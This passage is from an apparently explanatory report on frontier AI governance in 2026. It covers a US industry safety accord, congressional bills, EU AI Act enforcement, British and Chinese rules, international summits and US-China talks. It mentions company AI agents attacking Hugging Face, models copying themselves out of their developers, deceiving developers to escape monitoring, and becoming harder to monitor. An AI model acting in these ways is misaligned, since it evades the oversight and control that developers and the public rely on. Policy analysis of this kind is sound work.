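The signers disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu described it as formalising self-regulation. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. Vice President JD Vance said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

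The public wanted more than this. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken nine days before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported these figures and noted that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with the president. The gift may have helped the industry's access, but Trump already opposed new AI rules, so he would have preferred a mild agreement anyway.

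### Compliance so far

The accord had set no dates, so by early December there was little compliance to measure. On 3 December the White House published dates after the companies met with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company should form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

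These dates make the promises easier to check. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has an auditor, and a company without one will have to explain why. But hiring an auditor is easier than completing an audit, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to measure a company against.

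A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. A state attorney general may also sue it, so the accord could gain some legal force that its signers didn't intend.

### Four bills

Legislators who found the accord inadequate have drafted much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes the ban that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September.

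| Bill | Regulator | Power to block a model | Liability | Effect on state law | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New Commerce regulator, relying on independent verifiers | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | No new regime that Hashim and colleagues mention | Keeps stronger state laws | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Revised text, not passed |
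| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator, relying on independent verifiers | Yes; developers need approval before release | No new regime that Hashim and colleagues mention | Keeps stronger state laws | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce, with government evaluators inside companies | Yes, including emergency orders | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Keeps stronger state laws | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft |
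| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Bans superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits; pauses advanced development | Criminal penalties | States could not permit what it bans | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Introduced in September, not passed |

The FRONTIER Act changed the most before reaching its current form. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Trahan dropped that provision. Obernolte, who sponsored the original with her, is not formally on the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Republican support may have depended on preempting state laws.

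Some details of the July version would fill gaps in the state laws and the accord. It would have created an under secretary of commerce to license the independent verifiers, which is one answer to Desai's question about who checks the auditors. The under secretary would have had 180 days to write the main rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Unlike California's law, the July text, published by the same office as *The FRONTIER Act*, listed loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident whether or not it hurt anyone. It also covered a model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

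Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman requested in 2023. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, in which companies already wait for officials before releasing their strongest models. But a statute would have to state the grounds for refusal, and a court could enforce them.

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three Commerce bills. Government staff would test models before companies used them, even internally. CAISI could also require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read these powers as allowing CAISI to forbid fully automated AI research. No other bill with a Republican sponsor would let officials slow the AI race. In September, Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. When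 the bill's sponsors released an outline in November, Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once. If Trump signed it in January 2027, CAISI would get most of its new powers in July 2028. Amodei feared a far more damaging swarm of agents by September 2027.

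The Sanders and Casar bill would act sooner and on more systems, which is the main complaint against it. In November, *Reason* argued that its definitions would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The SAFE AI draft could reach a similar result through a regulator.

### What the new majorities can do

All unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Schiff introduced his bill a month before that date, so he can hardly have expected it to pass. These bills are mostly starting points for negotiation in the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats.

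Those majorities are large, but Democrats still could not legislate alone. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and, with 259 House seats, 31 House Republicans. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act is therefore more valuable than another dozen Democratic sponsors.

Investigations need no Republican votes. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that Congress would have to plant forests to print its subpoenas. According to Lau and colleagues, incoming chairs have promised to examine AI companies, data centres, Nvidia's chip sales and the industry's ties to the White House. A subpoena could produce documents that companies might not disclose voluntarily. Basu noted a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns well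 before the company's agents attacked anyone. A committee could demand records of those concerns and question the executives under oath.

Nvidia may take up much of Congress's attention to AI. Members of both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December about the diversion of chips to China, and more hearings are likely. Chip sales affect the race, but investigating them would not reveal how OpenAI or Anthropic tests its models.

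Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and Beyer on the Science Committee, which oversees NIST, the parent agency of CAISI. The Judiciary Committee normally handles liability. A broad bill could need the consent of all three committees, and any of their chairs could delay it.

One remedy is a special committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, declined in October to rule one out. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint House-Senate committee, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. Schumer has tried a central process before. His 2023 AI forums led to a policy "roadmap" in May 2024 that left legislation to the ordinary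 committees, and no frontier law followed.

A special committee would help only if it could send bills to the floor. The House's select committee on China can investigate and recommend, but it can't send bills to the floor. A similar panel on AI might bring the issue more publicity without solving the jurisdictional problem. Giving one existing committee the lead, with deadlines for the others, would attract less attention and might work better.

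### The case for caution

Some people who take the warnings seriously still think Congress should move carefully, partly because even good evidence about a new model can be ambiguous. Two months after Anthropic's announcement, the research group Epoch AI (2026) reported in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. An official who had to approve or ban the model in April would have had even less evidence.

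The tools for judging models are immature too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. It concluded that the most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that "do not yet exist". If Congress imposed these requirements now, companies might comply by running tests that prove little, and the public might trust the results.

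This objection is a strong reason not to require a pass mark now, and it partly justifies the long delay in the SAFE AI draft. It is a weak argument against rules that don't need a mature science of testing, since companies can already report escapes, secure their weights and let inspectors see their records. It makes sense to demand much better evidence for a ban than for a reporting rule, because a mistaken ban could remove a useful product from millions of people, while a mistaken reporting rule wastes some staff time.

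A government could also use a blocking power to punish its enemies. Trump's allies were attacking Amodei well before the accord, and Anthropic was the company that lost its models in June. Officials also delayed a release by OpenAI, whose president is a major donor to Trump's side, so politics is not the obvious explanation. But the administration hasn't published its criteria, so neither Anthropic nor officials can show whether the company was treated unfairly. A statute with written standards and a right of appeal would limit the discretion the president already exercises. It would also make the blocking power permanent, so the quality of the safeguards matters.

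The most influential objection to regulation in Washington is that China might overtake American companies while they wait for permission. That risk depends on what a law delays. A 30-day review holds up a release, but the developer can keep training its next model, so it mainly loses a month's sales. Rules on securing model weights would help the United States keep its lead, because a rival that steals a model benefits from the training without paying for it.

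Unlike audits or incident reports, limits on the growth of capabilities would deliberately slow the leading companies, and a Chinese developer that kept going would catch up. Supporters can reply that the lead is worth little if nobody can control the models, and that a slower American race might lead Chinese companies to take fewer risks too, though they can't promise that it would. The concern about China therefore gives Congress a reason to pair the pacing powers in the SAFE AI draft with negotiations in Beijing, but hardly any reason to reject audits or incident reports.

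## How Europe, Britain, China and international bodies have responded

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a frontier model, order its developer to withdraw it from the European market and impose a fine. Members of the US Congress are still drafting bills to create such a power. Britain has respected testers but no frontier AI law, and China has binding rules that mostly concern AI output shown to the public. The leading developers are American and Chinese, so what Europe and Britain can achieve depends partly on what the American and Chinese governments will accept.

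### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

Most of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Anyone who puts such a model on the European market must write technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

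That label applies to models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could therefore do harm across the whole EU. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulated attack, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against theft.

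The duty to reduce risks goes further than anything in SB 53, because the Commission can fault a company whose framework is weak, even if the company has followed it faithfully. But the European rules apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover models that a developer uses only inside its own laboratories, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

### How the frontier rules nearly fell

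The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, after OpenAI had lobbied to keep such models out of the act's high-risk category. By November, negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments were close to agreeing on two tiers of duties. Then France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules on the models themselves, and the talks broke down. The three governments circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would have published a description of each model, with no penalties at first.

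France had a promising developer in Mistral, founded that spring, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the law to regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O made the company's case to the French government, in which he had once served. Their argument about cost was reasonable, since compliance would burden a young European company far more than Google. But if model developers had no duties, the European businesses building on their models would have been responsible for flaws they couldn't inspect.

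The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. The deal kept the two tiers, with the open-source exemption and a threshold high enough to spare most European models of the time. France held out until February 2024, when all 27 governments approved the text. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the Parliament felt misled, because they had heard so much about the need for a European alternative to the American giants.

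Industry came close to removing the EU's rules on frontier AI, having won over the governments of the bloc's three largest economies. It failed because the European Parliament also had to consent. In California and New York, by contrast, opponents of a bill needed to persuade only the governor.

### The code of practice

The act sets out the duties for frontier AI in a few paragraphs, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how to meet them. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part from September 2024, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, criticised these workshops as privileged access.

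The code went through three drafts before the final version of July 2025, and the list of risks changed most noticeably. The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third made this optional. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Civil rights groups objected, while defenders usually argued that discrimination depends on how someone uses a model, and that the rest of the act covers those uses.

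The code also requires signatories to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company, within five days. They must bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or they search and find nobody qualified.

The first 26 companies to sign included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but no Chinese developer. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the act. Although signing is voluntary, the duties are mandatory, so Meta has to show that it complies in another way and can expect more questions from the regulator.

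### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act, covering its rules on general-purpose AI as well as those on high-risk uses. American companies and the Trump administration were also pressing Brussels to loosen its technology laws. The Commission at first ruled out any pause. That November it proposed one for the rules on high-risk uses, saying the technical standards companies needed were late.

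The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to begin. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. It also gave developers of existing systems until December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

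More than 120 civil society groups had campaigned against the wider package that included the Omnibus. On AI, they lost more than a year of protection against discrimination in hiring, credit and public services, but gained a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026. Politicians had strong reasons to support it after xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images of real people.

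The Omnibus left the frontier duties alone, which gives supporters of the distraction argument a real example. The code made discrimination optional partly because other rules would cover it, and the EU then postponed those rules while keeping the ones on catastrophic risk. Another explanation is that the high-risk rules affect thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe, while the frontier rules affect only a few companies, most of them American, and so had fewer domestic opponents.

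### Who enforces the frontier rules now

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI across the EU. Developers have had to follow them since August 2025, but nobody could punish breaches for the first year. The office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have a model taken off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

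The office has far less capacity than its powers require. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. The office also depends on companies to report incidents. Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post", according to Gao Ya (2026) of the Chinese business news service Yicai. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a complaints system that anyone can use.

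The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) reports these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

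Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, then asked European leaders to move from questions to evaluations if the answers were unsatisfactory, and eventually to fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers themselves declare, such as how much computing power they used, and asked the EU to develop the means to check these declarations. With 36 evaluators, the office could examine a few models closely but could hardly check every claim by every developer.

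### Britain's testers without a law

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says it has more than a hundred technical experts. They test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and publish research on safeguards. But the institute isn't a regulator. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models or reports of incidents, or ensure that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the institute's.

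The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal right to examine models, duty to report incidents or power to stop a release. British law also does not define how much risk is acceptable, so even a regulator with full access to a model would have no standard to judge it by.

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised to fill some of these gaps with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim more cautiously. Ministers never introduced the bill. They put it off in early 2025, when they were trying to stay close to the new Trump administration, and later talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

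In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. Britain now has expert inspectors for frontier AI but no law for them to enforce.

The government's concrete plans are narrower. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers will consider using a cybersecurity bill to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported. They are also preparing for emergencies involving autonomous agents. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) says the government couldn't agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

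By 1 December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. He had still not committed to new AI laws (Khan, 2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*).

### Did industry capture the technology ministry?

Geoff Mulgan thinks industry captured Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has since closed. He calls this "a fascinating case study" in his essay on the seven moves but gives no evidence for it there. Some evidence exists elsewhere. Technology companies had frequent access to the department's ministers. Matt Clifford, an investor in technology start-ups, wrote the government's AI plan of January 2025. The department also proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, which was close to what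 those companies wanted.

These facts show access and sympathy, but capture also requires that industry changed the outcome at the public's expense. On copyright, ministers backed away from their preferred option after musicians and writers protested. The abandoned frontier bill is stronger evidence of capture because developers benefited from its absence, but either the wish to please Washington or the hope of economic growth could explain the delay. Nobody has produced evidence that ministers dropped particular clauses after companies objected, which would settle the matter. The department also housed and generously funded the AI Security Institute, which a captured ministry would be unlikely to do, though companies may prefer an institute that can't give them orders.

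### China's rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and on synthetic media since January 2023. Its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering it to the public. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

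A 2024 technical standard explains how to prepare for the assessment. The company draws up at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer. The first risk listed is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy.

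Mulgan argues that China disproves the claim that a country must choose between regulation and frontier technology. He cites its strict rules on disclosing software vulnerabilities and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for doing a lot with little computing power. The example refutes the strongest American objection to prior approval, because the Chinese government checked hundreds of products before launch and the industry stayed competitive.

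But we can learn much less from China's experience about rules against catastrophic risk. The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they don't constrain training or internal use. Teaching a chatbot to avoid forbidden subjects also costs a developer far less than halting a training run. The rules may hold Chinese developers back somewhat, but the effect is hard to detect because American chip controls hold them back too.

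China has relied on softer measures to address loss of control. Seventeen companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and a government-backed framework from 2025 covers the danger but creates no penalties. Chinese developers also release many of their models for anyone to download, so they can't recall a model if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. The Commons committee warned that such models are difficult to control after release.

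### From Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have also held four international AI summits. The first was about catastrophic risk, and by the third it had become a side issue.

| Summit | Main result | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration, including the United States and China | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks | Prominent, alongside innovation and inclusion |
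| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; the United States and Britain refused | Marginal |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Marginal |

The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and led to the *International AI Safety Report*. At the Seoul summit, companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model they couldn't keep below them. This was the strongest promise from any of the summits, but governments could not enforce it. In the week after the Delhi summit, Anthropic dropped its own unconditional commitment to pause.

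The summits changed subject partly because each host chose the agenda. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. India wanted to discuss access to AI for poorer countries. Many of these had no models of their own, so they had more reason to fear missing AI's benefits than losing control of it. These were legitimate concerns, and a summit only about the risk of extinction would have interested fewer governments.

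The change of government in Washington mattered too. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. A year later, the American delegation's leader in Delhi said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

Lobbying is a less convincing explanation, at least as applied to every frontier company. Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and asked governments to enforce transparency about the companies' safety plans. It also wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI, which is an argument for racing.

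### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but they may not tell governments what to do, and their remit excludes military uses. The dialogue brings governments, companies and civil society together once a year, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027.

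The panel can help countries that have no testing institute by giving governments a shared account of the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. It can't inspect a laboratory or order a developer to hand over a model. The dialogue gives small countries a say that they lack in talks between the United States and China, but it makes no binding decisions.

The Security Council could in principle impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it can't restrain either country without that country's consent. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the council on AI on 23 September 2026.

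### The United States and China in autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration started its own talks in September 2026. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described each government as seeing the other as the obstacle. Shortly afterwards, officials met for what Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called the two countries' first AI dialogue, even as Trump publicly rejected such guardrails.

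Xi then visited Washington for three days. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump AI must remain "always under human control", and that the Chinese account of their talks included a proposal for joint work against AI misuse. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also adopted Trump's term "super intelligence".

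On 26 September, the day both governments published the results, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to the "hoaxes" of global warming and Russian interference. On working with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). Three days later, after meeting the AI companies' leaders, he again rejected both a slowdown and cooperation with China on safety, according to Gillund's *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid* (2026) in the Norwegian newspaper *Klassekampen*.

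Trump's refusal is easier to reconcile with his government's talks if "integrate" meant sharing technology. A country that is ahead in AI can warn its rival about an escaped agent without revealing how it trained the model. Even so, when a president calls the danger a hoax, his negotiators have little authority to offer limits and China has little reason to offer any.

The incident channel is still mostly a plan. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said it should let the US and Chinese governments quickly warn each other about serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after a warning. Without agreed definitions, a government might mistake an accident for an attack. For example, if a swarm of American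 AI agents broke into Chinese power stations, a phone call alone would not convince Beijing that nobody had sent them.

Bessent also wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before release, which China's public summary left out. In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that officials from both countries were considering AI cooperation as a possible result of the next leaders' meeting, in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at that meeting, on 19 November, Xi again asked for cooperation on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation.

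Xi's position is easier to take while China is behind. A joint limit would keep China from losing further ground, and Xi risks nothing by calling for one while Washington refuses. An American offer of a joint limit would test his sincerity better than another speech. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete globally, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

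### What an agreement between states would need

An agreement to restrain the race would have to cover every serious competitor. In the race model, exempting even one company out of five nearly tripled the risk of disaster. The serious competitors today are mainly in the United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading models, but a permanent agreement would also need rules for countries that might catch up. It would have to cover governments' own projects too. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI, exempts national security and lets each country decide how to deal with private companies, so an AI race could continue unrestricted under it.

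The parties would also need to verify compliance. This is made easier by the fact that frontier training takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and the data centres use enough power to be hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and check a developer's records, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one for customers. Better training methods also steadily reduce the number of chips needed to cheat. The British government has promised to support research on such problems.

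Arms control offers both a warning and a precedent for restraining AI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave each side the right to inspect the other's sites, and both destroyed the missiles it covered. An AI treaty would be harder to verify because improvements to software are harder to count than missiles.

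Penalties have to outweigh the reward for cheating. If a government keeps what it gains by cheating, G, whether or not anyone catches it, and loses L if caught, it has reason to comply only when the chance of being caught, p, satisfies

p × L > G

If a secret training run is worth $100 billion and the punishment would cost $150 billion, inspectors need a better than two-thirds chance of finding the run to deter it. If the punishment would cost only $50 billion, cheating pays even when detection is certain. Washington could punish China by cutting off chips, and China could answer an American breach by withholding rare earths. Either could also resume racing, but that threat deters only if the country making it could still catch up, so inspectors would have to find a violation within weeks.

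Other governments are pursuing international arrangements on AI before the United States and China agree. Burnham wants a deal when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and the AI Security Institute has warned that present safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Commons committee is gathering evidence for an AI safety convention that year. The EU hopes that Democratic control of Congress will make the United States more receptive. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, whose name recalls the Financial Stability Board that its prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. The Financial Stability Board writes standards but leaves enforcement to national regulators.

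A group of countries without the United States or China could still set conditions for selling AI in their markets, as the EU does. American and Chinese developers would have to meet those conditions or give up customers there. Companies that depend on sales abroad would have a strong incentive to comply, but the conditions would not cover a model that its developer kept for internal research or for its own government.
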